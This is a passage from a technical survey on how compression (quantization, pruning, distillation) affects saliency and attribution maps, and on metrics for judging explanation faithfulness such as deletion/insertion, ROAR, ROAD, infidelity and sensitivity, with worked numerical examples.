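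They present these results as curves, so exact comparisons with Rabbi and colleagues' results aren't possible. They also say that quantized models tend to focus on irrelevant parts of the image. Their evidence is example maps that readers can inspect, since a low similarity score shows only that the focus has changed, not that it has become worse.

### Pruning, distillation and localization

Park and colleagues presented their 2020 work as the first demonstration that compression distorts attributions. They compared Grad-CAM maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects in PASCAL VOC 2012 photos to show that the maps became worse, not just different. Their main localization measure is an area under the curve (AUC), given here on a scale of 0 to 100. It can be read as the chance that a random pixel inside the object has a higher map value than a random pixel outside it, so a map unrelated to the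 object scores about 50. A second measure, point accuracy, is the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the outline.

| Network (VGG16) | Weights, millions | Prediction score | Localization AUC | Point accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.22 | 91.83 | 88.79 | 80.21 |
| Distilled | 0.29 | 76.91 | 78.74 | 67.26 |
| Structured pruning | 3.27 | 83.76 | 79.98 | 75.29 |
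| Unstructured pruning | 0.53 | 87.42 | 84.13 | 75.43 |

The prediction score is mean average precision, which measures accuracy on photos that can contain several kinds of object. Size alone does not explain the drop in localization, which was almost twice as large in the network that lost whole channels (less than 5 times smaller than the original) as in the one that lost scattered weights (about 29 times smaller).

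Park and colleagues computed each network's localization score only on the images it classified correctly, because a network is likely to produce a poor map for an image it gets wrong. The 88.79 and the 78.74 are therefore averages over different sets of images, and the distilled network's set is probably easier. Scoring only the images that both networks classify correctly would fix this, and might well show a larger fall.

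Accuracy was not constant either. The prediction scores and the AUC values fall in the same order, so these networks had become worse in general. An ImageNet experiment in the paper's appendix is better evidence that the maps can change while accuracy holds steady. After Park and colleagues removed 60% of the weights and retrained, accuracy was almost unchanged (73.37% to 73.31%), but AUC fell from 81.64 to 76.01. Point accuracy hardly moved (91.90 to 91.21), so most of the change seems to have been away from the brightest spot. Cosine similarity with the original network's maps was still 0.975, so it barely reflected the change.

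On PASCAL VOC, cosine similarity fell further as the student shrank, to 0.705 at half the original width, 0.650 at a quarter and 0.563 at an eighth. To capture differences in intensity, Park and colleagues also measured the distance between the maps after scaling each to length 1, but this scaling removes the intensity. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is always 2 × (1 − cosine), so the second measure adds no information to the first. The published distances for the three students fit this relationship, since 29.84, 35.52 and 44.10 are each close to 100 × (1 − cosine).

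Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness*, found a closer link between explanation maps and accuracy. They removed filters from a VGG16 trained on small photos in 100 classes and measured how well the pruned network's maps correlated with the original's. With the HRank pruning method, the correlation stayed almost constant until the network had shrunk by 55%, roughly the point where accuracy began to drop. With two other methods, the correlation declined steadily, and accuracy began to drop once the network had shrunk by about 25%.

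This is hard to reconcile with Tan, who found that explanations changed drastically without a noticeable loss of performance and concluded that most popular explanation methods are not robust to even the simplest pruning. The explanation method may account for some of the difference. Mantowksy and colleagues used Deep Taylor Decomposition, which is closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation, the most stable method under quantization in the experiments by Chung and colleagues. That stability is desirable only if the maps depend on the network's weights.

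For distillation there is a more recent and more puzzling set of results. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled ResNet-152 into ResNet-34, which has about a third as many weights, and scored the maps against the PASCAL VOC outlines with two further localization measures:

- relevance mass accuracy = (sum of the map's values inside the object) / (sum of all the map's values)
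- relevance rank accuracy = (number of the N highest-valued pixels that lie inside the object) / N, where N is the number of pixels in the object

They applied both to Grad-CAM and to Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the coarse map with a pixel-level gradient map. They conclude that distillation passes on roughly which regions the teacher uses but not the fine detail. Two of their tables give conflicting evidence for the first part of this conclusion. In both, the distilled student has a Grad-CAM mass accuracy of about 0.08, but the undistilled ResNet-34 baseline scores 0.063 in one table and 0.0915 in the other. Distillation therefore appears to raise the score by 32% in the first and lower it by 10% in the second.

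The loss of fine detail is better supported. Guided Grad-CAM mass accuracy fell by 19% and 11% in the two tables, and it fell under all five distillation settings. Putting 90% of the weight on the teacher's outputs did the most harm, lowering accuracy and all four localization scores. But the students were pretrained networks that had 15 more rounds of training, and no student had the same extra training without a teacher, so it is unclear how much of the change came from distillation.

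The low values are another reason for caution, because a uniform map has a mass accuracy equal to the object's share of the image. A score of 0.08 is therefore worse than a uniform map's for any object that covers more than 8% of the image.

### When the map sits on the object

Arun and colleagues showed how well a map can locate disease without containing any information about a network. They averaged the outlines of all the collapsed lungs in their training and validation images and used the result as the "explanation" for every test image. This fixed picture scored 0.142 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly better than four of the eight explanation methods. Only XRAI, at 0.224, scored significantly higher than the picture. On a second dataset, with pneumonia, the average of the marked boxes beat every method except XRAI. This is probably because diseased areas tend to appear in similar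 places.

XRAI did poorly on another test, in which Arun and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. XRAI's maps for the fully randomized network remained more similar to the originals than maps of two unrelated X-rays typically are to each other. So XRAI was not sensitive enough to what the network had learned, even though it had the best localization and gave the most similar maps across two training runs. A developer who used XRAI to compare a model before and after compression could get high scores for both preservation and localization largely because of the method.

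A change in localization score can also mislead. *Agree to Disagree* describes a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognize hospitals, partly from a metal token that radiologists place on the patient. Some hospitals had more pneumonia cases than others, so recognizing the hospital predicted pneumonia reasonably well. If compression made such a network rely on the lungs instead, the localization score of a faithful map would rise because the network had improved, even though the explanations were no better.

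The meaning of a high score also depends on which region counts as correct. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* counts the whole brain, to avoid favouring areas that earlier research had linked to schizophrenia. A high score on that measure rules out a network that relies on the background of the scan, but little else.

### When the map has moved

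Low preservation has at least three possible causes. The explanation may have become less accurate. The compressed network may work differently from the original, and the new map may show this correctly, as in the earlier example with two identical inputs. Or the original network's map may already have been poor.

In the experiments by Rabbi and colleagues, MobileNetV2 looks like a mixture of the last two. Its LIME maps at 8 bits correlate at only 0.384 with the original network's, a larger change than for any other network except EfficientNet-B0. The gap between insertion and deletion scores was 0.153 for the 8-bit network but just 0.056 for the original, whose maps had hardly identified the regions that affected its predictions. By that test, the 8-bit maps explained their network better than the original maps explained theirs, although the low correlation on its own suggests serious damage.

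## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful to its model

Unlike preservation, faithfulness involves only one model, so a developer can measure it for a compressed network without the original. Most faithfulness tests change the parts of the input that the explanation ranks as important and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If a map puts most of its weight on one spot of a leaf, hiding that spot should greatly lower the probability of "rust", while hiding a clean part should hardly affect it.

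Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break faithfulness tests down into three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the real one, which change in output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of three common measures (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity), there is a model with a pair of explanations that the two measures rank in opposite orders.

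### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests of the kind that Rabbi and colleagues later applied to quantized networks. The deletion test starts with the full image and the network's probability for the class it predicts. It sets the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, records the new probability and repeats this until the image is blank. The score is the area under the probability curve, and lower is better, because removing the pixels that matter should make the probability fall early.

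Suppose a leaf image has four patches and the network gives "rust" a probability of 0.9. Removing the patches one at a time in the map's order changes the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.30. Removing them in the opposite order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, with an area of 0.68.

The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred start because a sharp-edged region on a plain background can look like a new object. For example, an oval piece of a photo might make a classifier predict "balloon". They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

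Both tests assume that a network's response to a damaged image shows how it uses the intact one. Their scores also depend on the network. On ImageNet photos, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 for deletion and 0.677 for insertion with ResNet-50, and 0.109 and 0.615 with VGG16. Only the insertion scores were better with ResNet-50, although Petsiuk and colleagues describe its values as better and attribute this to its being the better classifier. All four explanation methods they tested had lower, and therefore better, deletion scores with VGG16. A network that is less confident throughout would show this pattern, because both of its curves would be lower. An improved deletion score after compression may therefore mean only that the network has lost confidence.

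*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do better on the deletion test and spread-out maps on the insertion test. It prefers deletion because the images stay close to the real photo, whereas insertion starts far from it. This advantage applies mainly to the early steps, since deletion also ends with a nearly blank image.

A newer version of the test gives the early steps more weight. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) removes pixels twice, once with the most relevant first and once with the least relevant first. For a faithful map, the prediction should change quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The paper tracks the class the network predicted, even if the true label is different, because the map explains that prediction. For a compressed model, this is the class it predicted itself, not the original model's prediction.

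### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a similar pair of measures for explanations that select words from a text:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the selected words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(selected words alone)

In both formulas, p is the probability of the class the model predicts for the whole text. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but so is lower sufficiency, which is easy to misread because a low score means that the selected words suffice.

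Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and the explanation selects the word "superb". Without that word the probability is 0.4, and with only that word it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.5 and sufficiency 0.05, both good scores.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give conflicting scores when a text repeats its evidence. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", either word alone may be enough to keep the probability at 0.9. An explanation that selects only "superb" then has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0, the score it would get if the model had ignored the word. The explanation has to select both words to get a high comprehensiveness.

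An attribution assigns every word a score, so the tester also has to decide how many words count as selected. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. BEExAI's *Metrics*, the documentation for a software library that scores explanations, sets a single cut-off of 30%, so results from the two procedures are not comparable.

DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings as a baseline. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. They also tested attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that show how strongly it draws on each word. When the model had to decide how two sentences were related, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the random ranking's 0.487. On the film reviews, attention agreed more closely than LIME with the passages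 people had marked, but LIME was more faithful by both measures.

Some newer versions use the attribution's values directly instead of a cut-off, so an attribution with many high values can remove more of the text's information than one with a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this difference by adjusting the scores for the expected loss.

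### Removing features and retraining

If a model's accuracy falls after pixels are removed, the cause may be the lost information or the model's unfamiliarity with altered images. To separate these causes, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photos fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network failed largely because it had never trained on such images.

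Hooker and colleagues therefore train new networks in their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR). They compute an explanation for every training and test image, then replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, at levels from 10% to 90% of the pixels. At each level, they train a network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat each training run five times. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the explanations.

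One check of the test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone. On photos, plain gradient maps and two related methods did no better than random rankings, and often did worse.

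Retraining also makes ROAR less suitable for judging a particular compressed model. Take the earlier model g = x₁, for data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Its correct attribution is (1, 0), but if ROAR removes x₁, a new model can learn the task from x₂ and lose no accuracy. The false attribution (0, 1) gets the same result, because accuracy falls only after both features are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can delay the fall and that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanations. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in a dataset. ROAR can help in choosing an explanation method, but it does not test a particular compressed network, such as the one with rounded weights on a farmer's phone.

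The altered images can also give away the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a task where the network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so its removal leaves a flat patch in the same place. The retrained network can use the position of the patch to get the answer, accuracy stays high, and ROAR gives the good map a poor score. They express this as a sum, where the mask is the pattern of removed pixels:

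class information in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels, given the mask + information in the mask − information in the mask that the altered image does not reveal.

If a fixed colour marks every removed pixel, the altered image reveals the whole mask, and the last term is zero.

Rong and colleagues propose a test called Remove and Debias (ROAD), which fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the mask is harder to detect. ROAD measures the existing network's accuracy on the filled images instead of retraining it. Rong and colleagues report that skipping the retraining saved up to 99% of the computation without significantly changing the results. With a better explanation, accuracy falls faster when the most relevant pixels are removed first and more slowly when the least relevant are removed first. Earlier tests often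 ranked explanation methods very differently in the two orders, and ROAD made the rankings more consistent.

ROAD suits a compressed model better than ROAR does because it uses the existing network. It assumes that the fill removes evidence without adding any, which is less certain for large regions, where the fill can become a visible blur.

### Infidelity

Deletion, insertion and ROAR use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. Infidelity also uses the values. Xpression (2024), a score that combines explanation quality with compression, uses infidelity as its measure of quality. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

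INFD(Φ, f, x) = E_I [ (I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ].

Here f is the model's output for the class in question, x is the input, Φ is the attribution, and I is a random perturbation that lists the amount to subtract from each feature. The product I·Φ multiplies each amount by that feature's attribution and sums the results to give the drop in output that the attribution predicts. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I). E_I is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual drops over all perturbations, which software estimates by sampling. A lower score is better, and 0 means every predicted drop matched the actual one.

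The formula is written for attributions per unit of input, such as gradients. SHAP values are total contributions, so for them the term I has to be 1 for each feature the test removes and 0 for each feature it keeps. The two conventions are the same if every input is 1.

Suppose f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is 1 if a review contains "superb" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ does the same for "brilliant". Either word alone gives the full output of 1. At x = (1, 1), suppose the test removes the first word, the second word or both, with equal probability. The actual drops in output are 0, 0 and 1, respectively.

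| Attribution | Squared gap, I = (1, 0) | Squared gap, I = (0, 1) | Squared gap, I = (1, 1) | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Shapley (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Best possible (1/3, 1/3) | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The gradient is zero because a slight change in either input around (1, 1) doesn't change the output. Each word's Shapley value is 0.5, the average of the 1 it adds if it comes first and the 0 it adds if it comes second.

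The best possible attribution is an ordinary least-squares fit of the actual drops to the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues give a general solution that is equivalent to

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))].

In this example, the two words' attributions, a and b, minimize infidelity when 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, so both are 1/3. Their infidelity is still above zero, because one number per word cannot show that either word alone is enough.

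Before comparing methods, Yeh and colleagues multiply each attribution by the constant that minimizes its infidelity. In the example, this constant is 2/3 for the Shapley attribution, which becomes (1/3, 1/3), and its score falls to 0.111. The gradient attribution is (0, 0), so rescaling leaves its score at 0.333. Rescaling can therefore matter as much as the choice of explanation method.

### Choosing the perturbation

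An infidelity score depends on which perturbations the test uses, and changing them can reverse the ranking of explanations. If the test only removes one word at a time, the gradient (0, 0) scores a perfect 0. If it always removes both, the Shapley attribution scores 0, but so does every other attribution whose values add up to 1, including (10, −9).

Very small perturbations favour the gradient. *FRInGe* (2026) draws 50 random perturbations per image with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the two-word example, perturbations of that size would give the gradient an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley attribution 0.0002. These scores describe what happens when the input barely changes, which has little to do with removing a word. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the test changes one feature at a time by ever smaller amounts, the best attribution approaches the gradient. They also show that a certain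 weighting of feature subsets makes the Shapley value the best attribution. An explanation method can therefore score best because the test measures the same thing the method was designed to compute.

For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches, which measured between 10 × 10 and 30 × 30 pixels for ImageNet. Removing scattered pixels loses little information, because the surrounding pixels look much the same. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also uses square patches but fills them with random values, and treats the result as faithfulness under that procedure only. For the leaf app, patches about the size of a diseased spot would be sensible. BEExAI instead uses random noise with a standard deviation equal to the average distance between two points in the dataset, which is a large change for most inputs.

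Yeh and colleagues also checked whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained two classifiers on pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the image and the other on the caption. Sixteen people had to tell from an explanation which half the classifier used. They were right 47% of the time with gradient maps, whose infidelity was 0.55, and 88% of the time with the explanation that minimized infidelity. However, the perturbations for that explanation removed exactly one half of the picture, so it directly addressed the question the participants were asked. Accuracy with the other three explanations was between 47% and 53%, close to guessing, although their infidelity ranged from 0.35 to 0.55.

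### Why a simpler model can score better

Suppose compression turns f into g = x₁. The two models give the same output for every review that contains both words (x₁ = x₂ = 1) or neither (x₁ = x₂ = 0). The gradient of g at (1, 1) is (1, 0). It correctly predicts drops of 1, 0 and 1 for the three perturbations, so its infidelity is 0.

By this measure, compression has improved the gradient explanation from 0.333 to 0, although the method of explaining is the same. The score fell because g is a simpler model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and a gradient describes such a model perfectly. No attribution for f could have scored below 0.111. The attribution (1, 0) also explains the original model f poorly, since its infidelity for f is 0.333, as high as that of f's own gradient.

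Yeh and colleagues derive a general version of this, an upper limit on the infidelity of a gradient map that grows with the square of the model's maximum curvature, meaning how fast its slopes can change. They then compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained on images altered to mislead it, a method that tends to smooth the slopes. With this training, the infidelity of gradient maps fell from 2.42 to 0.36, and that of the map designed to minimize infidelity fell from 0.46 to 0.06, so much of the change must have come from the classifier. Smaller outputs may explain part of the drop, because infidelity is in squared units of output. If compression halves every output and the attributions halve with it, infidelity falls to a quarter, and rescaling the attributions does not remove this effect.

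*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also suggests caution when comparing scores across models. It builds a predictor from each set of explanations and tests how well that predictor reproduces the model's output on new data. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking by infidelity within the same dataset and model, but only 0.12 when the paper pooled different datasets and models.

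To separate the two causes, a developer can compute the lowest possible infidelity for each model with the same perturbations. The gradient's infidelity is 0.222 above the minimum of 0.111 for f, and equal to the minimum of 0 for g. The 0.111 difference between the two minimums comes entirely from the models.

### Sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues pair infidelity with a measure of how much an explanation changes when the input barely does. Max-sensitivity is the largest such change within a small distance r of the input:

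SENS(Φ, f, x, r) = max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖.

Lower scores are better, on the assumption that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. The measure resembles a preservation score, except that the input changes instead of the model.

The gradient of f shows how high sensitivity can arise. At (0.55, 0.5) the inputs add up to more than 1, so the output is flat and the gradient is (0, 0). At (0.45, 0.5) the sum is 0.95 and the gradient is (1, 1). Between these points the output changes by only 0.05, but the explanation moves by √2, about 1.41. The gradient of g is (1, 0) everywhere, so its sensitivity is 0 and the simpler model again gets the better score.

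Low sensitivity does not show that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation that is the same for every input has a sensitivity of 0, whatever the model does. Yeh and colleagues therefore look for ways to lower sensitivity without raising infidelity, such as SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the input. They illustrate this with a function of two inputs, a and b, whose output rises in small steps that depend alternately on one input and the other. At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b has no effect, but raising b by 4 raises the output by 2. The averaged gradient, about (0.5, 0.5), correctly predicts this rise.

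In their experiments, smoothing lowered the sensitivity of gradient maps on ImageNet from 1.16 to 0.59, while infidelity went from 0.25 to 0.24. Hooker and colleagues, using ROAR, found that SmoothGrad was no better than a single gradient map and sometimes worse. Both results can be right, because ROAR trains new networks to test how a map ranks individual pixels, while infidelity tests how well the map predicts changes in the existing network's output. The map with the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, 0.04, also had the highest sensitivity, 1.33, so infidelity and sensitivity can favour different explanations.

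As with infidelity, the score depends on how much the input is changed. Yeh and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.1 and sampled 50 nearby images. Sampling can miss the largest change in the explanation and so underestimate sensitivity. BEExAI sets r to the average distance between two points in the dataset. At that distance, the changed input may differ from the original as much as another leaf would, and a good explanation should change too.

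## Why faithfulness scores are hard to trust

Test images come with correct labels, so anyone can check a network's accuracy. Explanations have no such labels, because nobody has an independent record of why a network decided as it did. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) describes the paradox that people want explanations because they don't know exactly how a model behaves, but need that knowledge to judge the explanations. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) points out that without a correct explanation to compare with, nobody can confirm that a faithfulness test measures faithfulness either.

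Every such test is therefore indirect, and researchers have not settled on one. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from the 362 publications they reviewed into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly target faithfulness, more than any other quality, yet the review found no universally accepted way to measure it. Half of the 41 groups come from five or fewer publications each, and eight come from only one. The review counted only publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one, so these figures don't measure how often researchers use the metrics.

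### Inputs unlike the training data

Hooker and colleagues' experiment with random pixels showed that a network's output can fall simply because the network wasn't trained on photos with holes in them. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by first fine-tuning a copy of the network on images with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the image. These masks don't depend on any explanation, so their shapes can't reveal the class as they can in ROAR. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked pixels, never more than that share of the image. If the limit is 10% of 1,000 patches and the explanation selects 400, the test removes at most 100 of those 400 at a time.

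To check the faithfulness tests themselves, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality they already knew. They took maps from an established method and mixed in noise, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, assuming that more noise makes a worse explanation. They then measured how well each test ranked the six versions. The table gives the results for ResNet classifiers on two sets of small photos when the test removes the top-ranked pixels first. The signs are set so that 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse.

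| Test | SmoothGrad variant, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad variant, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Partial removal without fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, noisy Grad-CAM maps scored higher than clean ones under both plain removal and ROAR. A likely reason for the plain removal result is that a noisy map scatters its top pixels, and scattered holes may disturb a network more than one compact hole does. Partial removal without fine-tuning matched F-Fidelity in three of the four cases, so most of F-Fidelity's gain seems to come from removing fewer pixels at a time.

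The result depends on the assumption that the original map was good, since adding noise to a bad map does not necessarily make it worse. The fine-tuned copy is also a different network from the one that produced the explanation, although it is closer to that network than one trained from scratch would be.

The problem is smaller for text. With an LSTM, an older type of language network, plain removal ranked the explanations almost perfectly on film reviews and yes/no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest first removing random parts of the input, then using plain removal if accuracy falls slowly. Both the original and the compressed network need this check, because compression may have made the network more sensitive to missing parts.

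### What retraining tests

ROAR avoids unfamiliar inputs, but several well-known explanation methods did no better than random rankings when tested with it. Cai and colleagues argue that much of this result comes from features with negative attributions.

Suppose a network gives a leaf raw scores of 2 for rust, 0 for blight and 0 for healthy. A yellow patch then adds 1 to rust and 3 to blight. The probability of rust falls from 0.79 to 0.49, so the patch gets a negative attribution for rust even though it raised rust's raw score. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so it leaves this patch in the image when it retrains the network. The retrained network can use the patch to tell diseased leaves from healthy ones, so accuracy stays high and a correct attribution map gets a poor faithfulness score.

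Cai and colleagues therefore reverse the test by keeping the top-ranked pixels, removing the others and retraining. A better explanation then leaves higher accuracy. In the version that needs the least compute, they freeze the explained network except for its final layer, and retrain that layer on 10% of the training images for a tenth as many rounds. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

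They compared the tests on three small image datasets, each with a different network, after removing 90% of the pixels. Under ROAR, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random. Integrated Gradients was the best of the three on one dataset and the worst on another. When the test kept the top-ranked pixels instead, Integrated Gradients always ranked first.

Cai and colleagues treat that consistency as evidence for their version because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to perform best. This is partly circular, since a test of explanations ought to check that theory. Integrated Gradients also measures each pixel against a blank baseline, and the test replaces removed pixels with the same baseline, which may favour the method. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues give more independent support. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, all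 four tests, including ROAR, recovered the correct order on both photo datasets. On sensor readings from a boiler, however, plain removal in that order reached a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.86 for F-Fidelity, so reversing the order doesn't always solve the problem.

Keeping pixels instead of removing them does not answer the older objection that a retrained network is a different network. For the compressed model g = x₁, the false attribution (0, 1) also passes this test, because a network trained from scratch can learn the task from x₂. Retraining only the last layer reveals the error. The frozen layers before it still ignore x₂, so no final layer can recover the answer, and accuracy drops to chance. Freezing those layers is therefore better for judging a particular compressed network, and it takes less compute.

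A larger experiment on ImageNet shows that an explanation method can work on one network and fail on another. Cai and colleagues measured the area between two accuracy curves (larger is better), one for keeping the top-ranked pixels and one for removing the pixels with the largest attributions of either sign. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet-50 but 3.3 on the transformer Swin-T, where its curves were hardly distinguishable from random ones. A smoothed version scored about 30 on both. If a distilled student has a different architecture from its teacher, a lower faithfulness score may mean only that the explanation method suits the student less well.

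### Settings that change the result

Any removal test has to replace the removed pixels with something. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) lists three common choices: zeros, a blurred copy of the image, and random values with the same mean and variance as the input. The choice can decide the result. For example, if the diseased spot on a leaf is black and the test replaces pixels with black, removing the spot changes nothing, so a map that correctly marks the spot looks wrong.

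Many attribution methods measure a feature's importance against a baseline value that represents its absence. Cai and colleagues argue that a faithfulness test can be biased if it replaces features with a different value, because the attribution map was computed for another kind of absence. But using the same value favours methods that share that baseline. A practical check is to repeat the test with at least two replacement values and see whether the conclusion holds.

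Faithfulness scores also depend on how many pixels are removed. For plain removal on CIFAR-100 with the SmoothGrad variant, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 with the correct order when they used the whole curve. At single removal sizes, the correlation averaged only 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.37. A result from one cut-off, such as the top 30% of words, is therefore weaker evidence than an average over many cut-offs.

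Even with fixed settings, different metrics can rank the same explanations differently. Hedström and colleagues, for example, scored three explanation methods on a small ResNet trained on handwritten digits pasted onto photos. They used Pixel-Flipping, which works like the deletion test, and Faithfulness Correlation, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates their attributions with the change in output. Plain gradients ranked first by one metric and last by the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which such reversals were common, and recommends reporting the disagreements along with the scores.

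Faithfulness metrics can disagree even when all of them work, because metrics that measure different things can give different explanations the top score. Shanklin and colleagues proved this for three common metrics. Someone who wants to know which spots are enough for a diagnosis needs a different test from someone who wants to know which spots are necessary for it.

A method can also be designed to optimize a particular metric. Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce maps that maximize the insertion score. This makes sense if the score defines faithfulness well, but Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a metric may stop being a reliable check once a method optimizes it. Møller and colleagues partly address this concern by reporting good results on other measures, including sensitivity and a randomization test.

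### Testing the metrics themselves

Nobody can verify a faithfulness score directly, but researchers can check whether a metric behaves sensibly. Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a framework that does this by adding noise to either the input or the network's weights. A good metric should give similar scores when the noise is too small to change the predicted class, and clearly different scores when the noise is strong enough to change it.

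The framework applies two checks at each noise level, small and strong. The first is a statistical test that compares the scores before and after the noise is added. The second uses rankings. With small noise, it counts how many explanation methods keep their rank, and with strong noise, it counts how often the score gets worse. The average of the four results runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

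On ImageNet, Pixel-Flipping scored 0.698 and Faithfulness Correlation scored 0.480, averaged over input noise and weight noise. None of the ten metrics reached the maximum of 1. Scores close to 1 are hard to achieve because one of the four components is an average p-value, and p-values average about 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by chance.

After small noise was added, explanation methods kept their rank about 71% of the time under Pixel-Flipping but only about 34% of the time under Faithfulness Correlation. The second figure is no better than chance, because the ImageNet experiment compared three methods and a random shuffle would leave each in its place a third of the time.

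This matters for quantization because small changes to the weights resemble rounding. If a metric's ranking changes when the weights barely change, a different ranking after quantization is poor evidence that the explanations have changed. But MetaQuantus can show only that a metric is consistent, so a metric that reliably measured the wrong thing could still score well.

### Explanations that ignore the model

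An explanation method can produce convincing maps without using what the network has learned, as in the earlier example of software that draws the edges in a photo. Randomization checks test for this. One replaces the learned weights with random values, and XRAI did poorly on it. Another trains a network on shuffled labels, so it can't learn the real task, and compares its maps with a normal network's. If the maps hardly change, they probably depend more on the picture than on what the network has learned.

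Researchers disagree about how much a failed check proves. Hedström and colleagues cite several groups that found confounding factors in the weight test. One can arise with gradient-times-input, which gives every black pixel a value of 0 because its brightness is 0. For a white digit on a black background, the maps of a trained and a random network therefore agree on the whole background. A similarity score that includes the background can then be high even if the values on the digit are completely different. Comparing only the nonzero pixels would avoid this.

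Randomization checks can help rule out a method, but they can't show that a method is faithful. Software that used the network's weights as the seed for a random picture would produce maps that explain nothing, but it would pass the check because its map would change whenever the weights did.

### Models with a known answer

The closest thing to a real answer key is a model built by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025), a software package, includes such models. When it can determine the correct attribution by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually 0, it scores an explanation by its mean squared error from that attribution. For the model 0.7·x₁ + 0.3·x₂ at (1, 1), setting each input to zero in turn gives (0.7, 0.3), so an explanation of (0.5, 0.5) has an error of 0.04.

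Such tests can show that an explanation method fails on a mechanism it should handle, or that the software has a bug, but not that the method works on a trained network with millions of weights. The correct answer can also depend on the definition used. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), removing one input at a time gives scores of (0, 0), while the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

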